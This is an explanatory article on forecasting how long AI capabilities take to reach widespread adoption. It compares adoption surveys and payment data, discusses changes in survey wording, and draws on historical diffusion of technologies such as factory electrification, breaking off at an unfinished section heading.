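# Forecasting the time from AI capability to widespread adoption, and using the forecast to time policy

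## What happens between an AI announcement and widespread use

The adoption lag of a technology is the time from a specified starting event, such as its announcement or release, to a specified level of use. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies announce new capabilities long before most organisations use them, and even longer before they change how anyone works. Forecasting the lag draws on the study of diffusion, which is how a technology spreads among people and organisations and how its use grows within each of them.

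Economists often class AI with electricity and the computer as a general-purpose technology. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, lists three characteristics of such technologies: people adopt them widely, they prompt further inventions, and they keep improving. The paper finds suggestive evidence that generative AI, which produces text, code and images, has all three. This makes its adoption harder to date than a simpler invention's. A better light bulb is useful as soon as someone installs it, but factory owners got little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them. And because the technology keeps improving, organisations rarely end up using the version that the developer first announced.

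### One coding agent, stage by stage

A capability typically passes through eight stages. It exists inside a laboratory, then its developer announces it and releases it. Someone builds it into a product. Organisations try the product, then use it routinely, then reorganise work around it. Finally, the effect appears in productivity figures. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a good example because most of its dates are public. It is a coding agent, a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and then reads files, writes code and runs commands largely on its own.

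Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, built the prototype of Claude Code in September 2024, and Anthropic gave a version to its staff that November. Gergely Orosz reported in *How Claude Code is built* (2025) that half of the company's engineers were using it by the fifth day. Anthropic's chief executive was surprised enough to ask Cherny whether someone was forcing engineers to use it, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Few tools spread through a workforce in a week, but these users were programmers at an AI company, they paid nothing, and the colleagues who made the tool could act on their complaints quickly.

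Cherny explained in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview, that the engineer had built the prototype on the same programming interface Anthropic offered to outside developers. The underlying model was therefore already on sale, but it lacked a product that let it work in a programmer's terminal. The stages can occur in a different order, as they did here, where the model was released before the product that made it useful for this purpose.

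Anthropic announced and released Claude Code at the same time, in February 2025, though only as a "limited research preview" (The Decoder, *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model*). Other capabilities may stay inside the laboratory longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, describes legal, regulatory and strategic constraints that can keep a system from becoming widely available.

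The number of people who have tried a tool is a poor guide to routine use. Microsoft began giving selected divisions access to Claude Code in late 2025, and in early 2026 its engineers also took up Copilot CLI, a similar agent from GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed the Copilot CLI rollout from January to April and separated first use from retention, defined as activity on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with first use. Engineers who had used an older form of Copilot on 60 or more days in the preceding 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying the new agent than engineers who had not used the older form at all. But previous users of the older form, heavy or light, had 12 to 15% lower odds of staying with the new agent.

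Use can also fall. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft told most of its engineers that their Claude Code licences would end and directed them to Copilot CLI. In such a case, a forecast about one product can be wrong even if a forecast about coding agents is right.

The best record of routine use comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer, in June 2025, set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a package of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026, when output per engineer approached the target. Setting the goal had little immediate effect. Engineers' output rose by about 12% when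 they started using AI tools, and kept rising as their use accumulated. The company paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments, so the paper treats its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

By then, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. It is hard to tell from the data whether this was a better way of working or a sign of overload, though reversals of merged code stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the code and barely present in older parts.

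AI's effect is hard to trace in productivity figures. US output per hour in nonfarm business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, but that number does not separate AI from other influences. Baily and colleagues point out that older digital technology may already be part of the trend, in which case generative AI must match its contribution just to keep growth at the same rate. Counts of merged pull requests are not a reliable measure either, since a company can merge twice as many without producing twice the value.

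### Breadth, depth and the S-shaped curve

Breadth of use is the share of people or organisations that use a technology at all. Depth of use is how much adopters use it, which researchers can measure by hours, tasks or redesigned processes. Breadth and depth can differ greatly. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 50% of US workers had used AI at work and 13% used it daily.

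A technology can be widely used and still have little effect on the economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it seldom, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding estimate for labour productivity was a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. A forecast based on the 40% alone would be far too high. These figures are more than two years old and use has grown since, but estimates of the economic effect still need to account for hours of use.

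Public code provides more recent data on both quantities. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and co-author labels. In early April 2026, it found traces in about 72% of projects created since the end of August 2025, compared with 26% of older projects. A companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects had such traces in mid-October 2025.

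To measure how heavily projects used agents, Robbes and colleagues looked at projects with both agent files and visible agent commits (commits are the individual saved changes that make up a project). An agent had helped with more than a fifth of the commits in 52% of the new projects and 26% of the older ones. The 72% probably overstates how far agents have spread through new software in general, because many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, although hidden use biases the figure downward. Even so, the contrast between new and old fits what He and colleagues saw inside one company. New work can start out with the technology, while existing work has to convert, so adoption spreads partly because new projects slowly outnumber old ones.

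The share of people using a technology often follows an S-shaped curve over time, called an adoption curve. It is nearly flat at first, when few people know the technology and the early versions are awkward. It steepens as users multiply and other people see them using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this at Microsoft, where an engineer's odds of first trying Copilot CLI were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager had used it in the previous fortnight than when none had. Those colleagues may also share needs, so imitation may not explain the whole difference. Growth slows when the remaining non-users have the least to gain or face the most obstacles, and the curve flattens at a level called the ceiling. Breadth and depth have separate curves, and breadth can be close to its ceiling when depth has barely begun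 to rise.

### The adoption lag and the deployment gap

The length of an adoption lag depends heavily on when you start counting. Every row below ends in the same month, by which time AI tools were writing about 90% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied.

| Starting event | Date | Months to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of Claude Code | September 2024 | 19 |
| Release to Anthropic's staff | November 2024 | 17 |
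| Public research preview | February 2025 | 14 |
| The company's productivity goal | June 2025 | 10 |
| First Claude Code usage records at the company | July 2025 | 9 |

All five figures are correct, and the longest is about double the shortest. The company's engineers also used a rival product, Cursor, whose usage records begin in February 2025, so a forecaster interested in AI coding tools in general would need another starting date.

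The deployment gap is the difference, at a given date, between what the best available AI can do and what organisations use it for. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give an example from everyday users of ChatGPT. Nearly a year after the first release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. OpenAI then closed part of the gap with a change to the product. It released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically.

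A wide gap between the best available AI and the AI in use can come from fast progress, though people often treat it as proof of slow adoption. Suppose that organisations use whatever was best *L* years ago, and that capability on some scale rises by *r* points a year. The gap is then *r* × *L*. With progress of 10 points a year and a lag of two years, it is 20 points. If progress speeds up to 20 points a year and the lag shortens to eighteen months, the gap grows to 30 points, even though organisations are adopting faster.

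Coding agents have improved quickly. In a December 2025 note that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted, Cherny recalled that a year earlier Claude had worked for seconds or minutes at a time and had struggled with simple commands. In the thirty days before the note, Cherny had merged 259 pull requests, and Claude Code had written every line. A firm that tested Claude Code at its release and then shelved it would by then have had a badly outdated idea of what the tool could do.

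### Why a forecast must name both endpoints

A forecast that AI will spread in months and a forecast that it will take decades can both be true if they cover different stages. Sarma and colleagues condense the spread of AI into three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society begins to change measurably. They note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that interval runs only from release to first use. The productivity benefits of electricity, which belong to the last stage, took nearly forty years to show after the first central power station. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different events.

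In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap may partly reflect an expected adoption lag, since automating labour requires deployment as well as capability. But it is not a reliable measure of that lag, because answers in the same survey shifted by ten to fifteen years depending on how a single definition was framed.

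A usable forecast states the starting event, the population, and the level of use that counts as widespread. An example is "Within three years of a coding agent's public release, half of US software firms will use one every working day." A forecast that "coding agents will be widespread by 2028" can't be proven wrong because it doesn't define "widespread." Defining these terms does not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions, and how fast AI will spread remains in dispute.

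These distinctions matter to governments because public benefits and harms arise at different stages. Higher national output, displaced workers and new demands on schools all depend on mass use, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour and education policy can follow the economic changes as they appear. But a system that helps people break into computer networks or misuse biological research can do harm with only a few users. Some effects need no users outside the developer, as when a laboratory's own systems speed up its AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as deployment. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code every day for months before any customer could, which is deployment in all but the commercial sense. Still, for harms that need few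 users, or none outside the laboratory, the date of mass adoption is too late to help governments time policy.

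## Choosing what counts as adoption and when to start the clock

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to 3 May 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey that the consultancy McKinsey began the next day, found that nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use at their organisations. A forecast that most firms will use AI by 2028 has already come true by McKinsey's figure but is far from coming true by the Census Bureau's.

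Both figures can be right, because the two organisations asked different people different questions and weighted the answers differently. A forecaster has to understand these differences before choosing one figure to settle a forecast.

### Who answers, and what counts as a yes

The Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. It divides a sample of about 1.2 million employers into six panels and surveys one panel at a time, so it contacts each firm once every twelve weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 20,000 firms replied to each survey at the end of 2025. A firm counts as a user if it used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The Bureau does not specify who at the firm should reply, and 10 to 11% of respondents say they do not know. Every firm counts equally, and about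 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so very small firms weigh heavily in the result. The latest adoption rate is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to the running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Bick, Blandin and Deming survey workers instead. Their quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, gives the share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" It rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. This measure includes an office worker who drafts letters with ChatGPT on a private account, even if the firm's owner would tell the Census Bureau that the firm uses no AI. But people can report only the AI they notice, and some will not think of the AI summary above their search results. Worker surveys also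 differ from one another. In November 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reported that adoption had recently fallen in one of the three worker surveys it tracks, but had kept rising towards 50% in the other two, this one and Gallup's.

Payment records avoid the problems of memory and wording. Ramp, which handles corporate spending, checks which of its customers paid for an AI product in a given month. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the share was 56.8% in October 2026. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that any positive payment counts, whether or not anyone used the product. Ramp also cannot see staff using free tools or AI features inside other software. Its roughly 85,000 businesses are all customers of one platform, and reports of the figure can easily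 omit this. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) opens by saying that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, although the index behind it covers only Ramp's customers.

Surveys of executives and managers give the highest figures. McKinsey's survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and it weighted their answers by each country's share of world output. It counts an organisation as using AI if it does so regularly in at least one business function. McKinsey has changed its definition three times since 2017, when a company had to use AI in a core part of the business or at scale, so its long-run chart combines different measures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior leaders at US firms in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. Allen reports that their answers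 in November 2025 implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI.

In Europe, national statistical offices ask firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies, such as speech recognition or software that generates text. The question goes to whoever is responsible for IT. The share of firms across the EU using at least one of these technologies rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. National results for 2026 suggest that this average is already out of date. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives 37% for Germany, up from 26% a year earlier. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) gives 55% for Finland, up 17 percentage points in a year.

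| Measure | Who answers | What counts | How answers count | Newest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey (Kent Applied) | US employers of any size | AI in any business function, last two weeks | Each firm equally | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Worker survey (Bick and colleagues) | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for one's job | Each worker, adjusted to match the workforce | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
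| Ramp payments (Kharazian) | Nobody; Ramp reads its records | Any payment for AI in the month | Share of Ramp's business customers | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Atlanta Fed survey (Allen) | Senior leaders of US firms | Any AI use by the firm | By number of employees | 78% (November 2025) |
| McKinsey survey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Managers and staff in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | By country's share of world output | 89% (May to June 2026) |
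| EU survey (data.europa.eu) | IT decision-makers, firms with 10 or more employees | Any of eight technologies | Each firm equally | 20.0% (early 2025) |
| The same, Germany (Destatis) | As above | As above | As above | 37% (2026) |
| The same, Finland (Statistics Finland) | As above | As above | As above | 55% (spring 2026) |

Differences in method explain much of this spread, but not all of it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who compare the European and American surveys in *Mind the Gap*, note that the Atlanta Fed's figure falls only from 78% to 69% when each firm counts equally, so weighting explains little of the gap with the Census Bureau's 18% at the time. (In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) also report 69%, for firms in four countries.) The sample explains more, because firms with 250 or more employees make up 27.4% of the Atlanta Fed's respondents but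 only 0.9% of US firms.

Senior executives may also know more about their firms' AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, but that would not easily explain the gap in Germany. Yotzov and colleagues found that 65% of German firms used AI, weighted by employment, while the official survey found 26% with a similar list of technologies. The official survey goes to the people who run their firms' IT, who should know whether their firms use AI. Allen raises the possibility that senior leaders now feel some pressure to say they use AI, but nobody has measured how much this inflates their answers. Until someone does, it is sensible to forecast one named series rather than an average of several.

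### The question that changed in November 2025

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". At first 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully say no. The question was also difficult for software companies, since many do not think of themselves as producing goods, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

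Asking only about production gives a much lower adoption rate. European firms answer both versions of the question, and in 2025 about 20% of them used AI for some purpose but only 4% used it for production. It is less clear whether the Bureau meant to ask the narrower question. Allen describes the original wording as a deliberately conservative attempt to capture significant use. Bick and colleagues think the Bureau's notice of the change suggests it had always meant something broader.

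The federal government shutdown then stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025. When the survey resumed, the Bureau asked about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3% in the first reading and reached about 18% by the end of the year.

Nearly all of this jump of about 7 points in two months came from the new wording. The old series had gained 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month, so two more months at that pace would have added less than one point. On a chart without a note, the jump looks like a surge in adoption, and a reader who extended the line from 10% to 17.3% would expect every business in the country to be using AI by the autumn of 2027. The new series took 46 weeks, until early October 2026, to gain another 7 points.

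The old series had already misled people in the other direction. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing AI use falling from about 14% to about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew it a year later. Under the new wording, use among these firms rose quickly, from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The 12% and 40.7% figures come from differently worded questions, so they don't show that use more than tripled in a year.

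It is safer to treat the old and new numbers as separate series, and to calculate growth only within each, than to correct for the break by multiplying the old numbers by 1.8 or so. Allen's breakdown by industry shows that the new wording raised the measured share by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where much of the AI use is presumably in the office and not on the production line. No single factor fits both industries, and the right factor for 2023 may differ from the one for 2025.

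The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. An executive order had directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", so the form now uses "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI and a new set of examples. The last national reading before the change was 24.6%, and the next two were 24.2% and 25.0%, so any effect on the total looks small. In health care and social assistance, the share fell from 27.6% to 24.6% at the switch. Confusion over the new term might explain the drop, but the sector's figure had moved by three points between earlier surveys when the question hadn't changed.

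European series have breaks too. In 2025 the EU added an eighth technology to its list, software that generates pictures, video or sound, so a little of that year's rise from 14% to 20% may come from the longer list.

### Counting firms, employees and hours

The same survey answers give different overall adoption rates depending on whether each answer represents one firm or that firm's jobs. The table below combines Willison's averages of six Census surveys up to early October 2026 with Allen's figures on how firms and jobs divide by firm size. The first rate is approximate because it merges four smaller groups, whose rates range from 21.1% to 23.8%.

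| Employees at the firm | Share using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | about 23% | 95.0% | 26.6% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

Multiplying each rate by the share of firms and adding the results gives about 23%, which agrees with the national average over the same six surveys. Weighting by employment instead, using the last column, gives about 34%. JBizNews (2026) reported a similar difference in the Census Bureau's own calculation for November 2025 to January 2026, which was 18% when counting firms and roughly 32% when weighting by employment.

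The 34% is roughly the share of workers at firms where someone uses AI, and many of them may never use it themselves. An employment-weighted figure suits a forecast of how many jobs AI might affect. A programme to help small businesses would need the count of firms, because the weighted figure is dominated by large employers, which the programme doesn't serve.

Adoption looks lower still when measured in hours. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and 39.2% had used it in the previous week. Workers used it for 6.3% of all work hours, and by their own estimates it saved 2.2% of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The hours figures are rough. In their international survey, Bick and colleagues asked people to choose a band of daily use and counted an answer of 15 to 60 minutes, for example,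 as 37.5 minutes. They counted someone who used AI on "some days" as using it on half the days. Such errors affect the level more than the trend, as long as the bands stay the same.

Comparisons between countries also depend on whether adoption is measured by users or hours. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI, about 1.7 times the Italian share of 25.6%. But the share of work hours spent using it was more than three times as high in America, at 5.2% in that survey, as in Italy, because American users also used it more.

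Spending is even more uneven. In October 2026 the median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200. Among McKinsey's respondents, 89% reported regular use, but only 44% said AI was scaling across the enterprise and 37% attributed any effect on operating earnings to it. Adoption has therefore already passed a threshold of "half of firms" on two or three measures of breadth, but it remains far below that threshold on most measures of depth.

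### One threshold from three starting dates

Suppose the threshold is 40%. American use passed it in the worker survey for the fourth quarter of 2025, whose interviews took place in November. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the Census average was 40.7% in October 2026 and probably passed 40% a few weeks earlier.

The clock could reasonably start at any of at least three points. OpenAI opened GPT-3, arguably the first language model that outside developers could put to general use, in June 2020. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For a recent agent, the clock could start with the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

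| Starting event | Months until 40% of workers (November 2025) | Months until 40% of large firms (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 opens to developers, June 2020 | 65 | 76 |
| ChatGPT launches, November 2022 | 36 | 47 |
| Claude Code preview, February 2025 | 9 | 20 |

The longest lag is more than eight times the shortest. Moving the start from GPT-3 to Claude Code shortens the lag by 56 months, while switching between the two measures changes it by 11 months. The choice of measure still matters. If the second column covered all firms, it would be empty, because only 25.0% of them reported using AI by the start of November 2026.

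The 9-month figure is the least reliable. About a third of workers already used generative AI when Claude Code came out, so most of the rise attributed to the new agent came before its release. That rise also consisted largely of people using chatbots. The Census figure, at the other end of the table, has a related problem. For most of this period, the Bureau's examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition, which some firms were using well before 2020.

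A lag is meaningful only if the adoption measure tracks the same capability that was released. For agents, a closer match is the share of McKinsey's respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue who said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function. That share rose from 27% in mid-2025 to 40% in May and June of 2026, about 15 or 16 months after the Claude Code preview. It doesn't measure use of Claude Code specifically, and the sample isn't typical of businesses, but it does exclude people who only use a chatbot.

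The best starting event depends on the purpose of the forecast. ChatGPT's launch is a natural choice for measuring how long a new kind of consumer product takes to reach the workplace. For a rule that depends on the next generation of agents, the clock should start at an event that will also be observable when that generation arrives. A public release is usually observable, but the date a capability first worked inside a laboratory may never become known.

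### Writing a question that can be settled

Even a forecast that names its starting event, population and level of use can end in a dispute over the data. These checks catch most of the problems described above.

- **Start.** Make sure the measure counts the thing that the starting event released.
- **Population.** State the country and the smallest firm included. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees removes most American businesses.
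- **Wording.** Copy the survey question in full, with its time window. "Uses AI" could mean last week, this month or at all.
- **Weighting.** Say whether the percentage refers to firms, employees or work hours.
- **Threshold.** Choose a level that the series has not yet reached, and do not let one noisy reading decide the matter. The national Census figure dropped from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys in early 2026, then recovered.
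- **Source and date.** Name the publisher and the table. Say whether the deadline applies to the period the survey covers or to the day the result appears.
- **Breaks.** Decide in advance what happens if the wording changes or the survey stops. Within thirteen months the Census Bureau lost six weeks to a shutdown and changed its AI question twice. It also selects a new sample of firms every year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

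A question that passes these checks might read: "Will the Census Bureau's national estimates of the share of US employer businesses using AI in any business function, counting each firm equally, average at least 35% over six consecutive surveys, the last covering a period that ends by 31 December 2027?" Six surveys make one full cycle through the Bureau's panels. The question also needs a rule for breaks in the data, such as "If the Bureau replaces 'any of its business functions' with different words, the answer will be based on the last six estimates under the present wording. If it publishes fewer than six before the deadline, the question is void."

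## Making a first estimate from earlier technologies

Forecasters often start by asking how long similar technologies took to spread. These past cases make up the reference class, and the choice of class can move the estimate from a few years to half a century. Much of the difference arises because historical figures for "adoption" measure very different stages, such as a country's first telephones, the year when 40% of workers used a computer, and the decade when electric factories became more productive.

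### What the 40-year averages measure

Economists have estimated when countries adopted major technologies over the past two centuries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covered 25 technologies in 139 countries, from spinning spindles to the internet, and found an average of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, added mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric cars, and found an average of 41 years across 31 technologies in 139 countries.

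The three averages support each other less than they seem to, because the studies share a method and many of the same technologies. The lags also vary widely around these averages. In Comin and Mestieri's results, a tenth of the lags were 8 years or shorter and a tenth were 82 years or longer. The average lag was 130 years for spindles and 6 years for the internet.

Most of this spread comes from differences between technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2008) attributed 54% of the variation to the technology and 18% to the country, in a draft of their paper that put the average at 47 years. Fink and colleagues found a similar imbalance. A forecaster therefore gains more from picking comparable technologies than comparable countries.

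Historical records seldom say when a technology first reached a country, so these economists infer the date from later use. For telephones, they plot the number of lines relative to national income, on a logarithmic scale, for each country and year. They assume that the curve has the same shape everywhere, steep just after arrival and then bending towards a steady trend. In a simplified form that Fink and colleagues give, the curve is

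log of use = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *t* is the calendar year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the lag. A larger *D* shifts the curve to the right, while a smaller *a* shifts it down, which means the country uses the technology less. The full version also adjusts for national income and other influences on demand.

Suppose a technology was invented in 1950 and we compare three countries in 1990. Country A received it after 10 years and has had it for 30. Country B received it after 30 years and has had it for 10. The slope of the last term is *c*/30 in A and *c*/10 in B, so use is rising faster in B, but its growth is also slowing faster. Country C received the technology at the same time as A but uses half as much, so its curve runs parallel to A's at a lower level. B and C might own the same number of machines in 1990, but B's curve would bend more sharply,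 showing that B started later.

This works only if the data capture the bend. Comin and Mestieri kept 65% of their estimates, and Fink and colleagues kept 57%. They dropped the rest because the estimates were too imprecise or implied an arrival date too far before the invention. Comin and Mestieri also tested their assumption that the curve has the same shape in every country by letting the shape vary. They could not reject a common shape in 94% of cases, and the lags estimated this way closely matched the original ones.

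The estimated lag ends when a country begins to use a technology, so it doesn't measure how long most people or firms there take to adopt it. Comin and Mestieri found that, once a technology had arrived, countries outside the West used it on average only 47% as intensively as Western countries. That gap was wider for newer technologies, even though they arrived after a shorter lag.

AI chatbots have already passed this stage in most of the world. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in more than 150 countries, less than three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Claude was in use in both Israel and Nigeria, although use per working-age person was seven times the world average in Israel and one fifth of it in Nigeria. The 42-year average is therefore no help in forecasting when chatbots will arrive in offices,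 because they already have.

### Have lags become shorter?

Adoption lags have fallen for two centuries. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend implies that a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a country elsewhere. For a technology invented in 1983, the figures are 11 and 14 years. Comin and Hobijn point out in a 2008 draft that the acceleration began long before digital technology or post-war globalisation, so neither can be its only cause.

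The newest technologies do not all fit the trend, as the results from Fink and colleagues show.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

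Solar power took longer to become widespread than electricity did. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, scalability and policy support may explain why adoption times for energy technologies differ from those for digital ones, and from one another. If so, a forecaster should choose past technologies for comparison by what they need to work, rather than by how recent they are. A chatbot's needs are similar to the internet's, but a household robot's may be closer to an electric car's.

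The very short lags for mobile networks need some discounting because the data count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The data also end in 2023, so 4G could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that will take longer are missing from the average. Only 98 of the 1,275 estimates are for technologies from after 1990, and all 98 are for generations of mobile network. The paper's abstract gives an average of 15 years for technologies since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the 7 and 2 years in its own results. The evidence for a long decline in lags is good, but it doesn't show that new technologies in general now arrive within a couple of years.

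### Electricity in American factories

The electric motor is the best-known case of slow reorganisation. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why rapid progress in computing had brought disappointing gains in productivity. The gains from the dynamo, or electric generator, had also been slow to arrive. According to History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

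In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine uses engineering journals and industrial statistics to trace American manufacturers' shift to electric power. A manufacturer probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883.

| Year | Years since 1883 | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 6 | less than 1% |
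| 1899 | 16 | 5% |
| 1909 | 26 | 25% |
| 1919 | 36 | 53% |
| 1929 | 46 | 78% |

These shares include motors that changed little about how a factory worked. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire building.

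The first owners to electrify usually replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This could save only a little money, because energy for electric power made up roughly 0.5 to 3% of production costs, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

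In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings, which would have been very awkward to run from one main shaft.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space that shafts had occupied, and extend a building without interrupting production. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports on electric driving and wrote that output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

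Engineers therefore knew about the benefits early, but unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. One obstacle was that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines for unit drive. Unit drive also often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Cheap electricity from utilities was not widely available until the 1910s. Few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, and one Maine shoe factory was still using an electric motor to turn its shafts in 1962.

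Nobody collected national figures on how factories arranged their motors, so Devine dates the spread of unit drive from technical debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. That timing fits the productivity record. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

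Electricity was only part of that cause. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages, relative to prices, rose to 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a new reason to use labour efficiently, and good conditions for investment in the 1920s let them build new plants. If wages had been lower or the economy weaker, the same motors might have taken longer to pay off. The delay of about forty years depended on these conditions, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a constant.

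Some important technologies don't require reorganisation. Devine notes that when American factories switched from water power to steam, before electrification, they kept their shafts and belts and changed little besides the power source. Before applying the timetable of electrification to a new AI tool, a forecaster should ask whether most of the tool's benefit depends on changing how people work.

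### Four technologies on one clock

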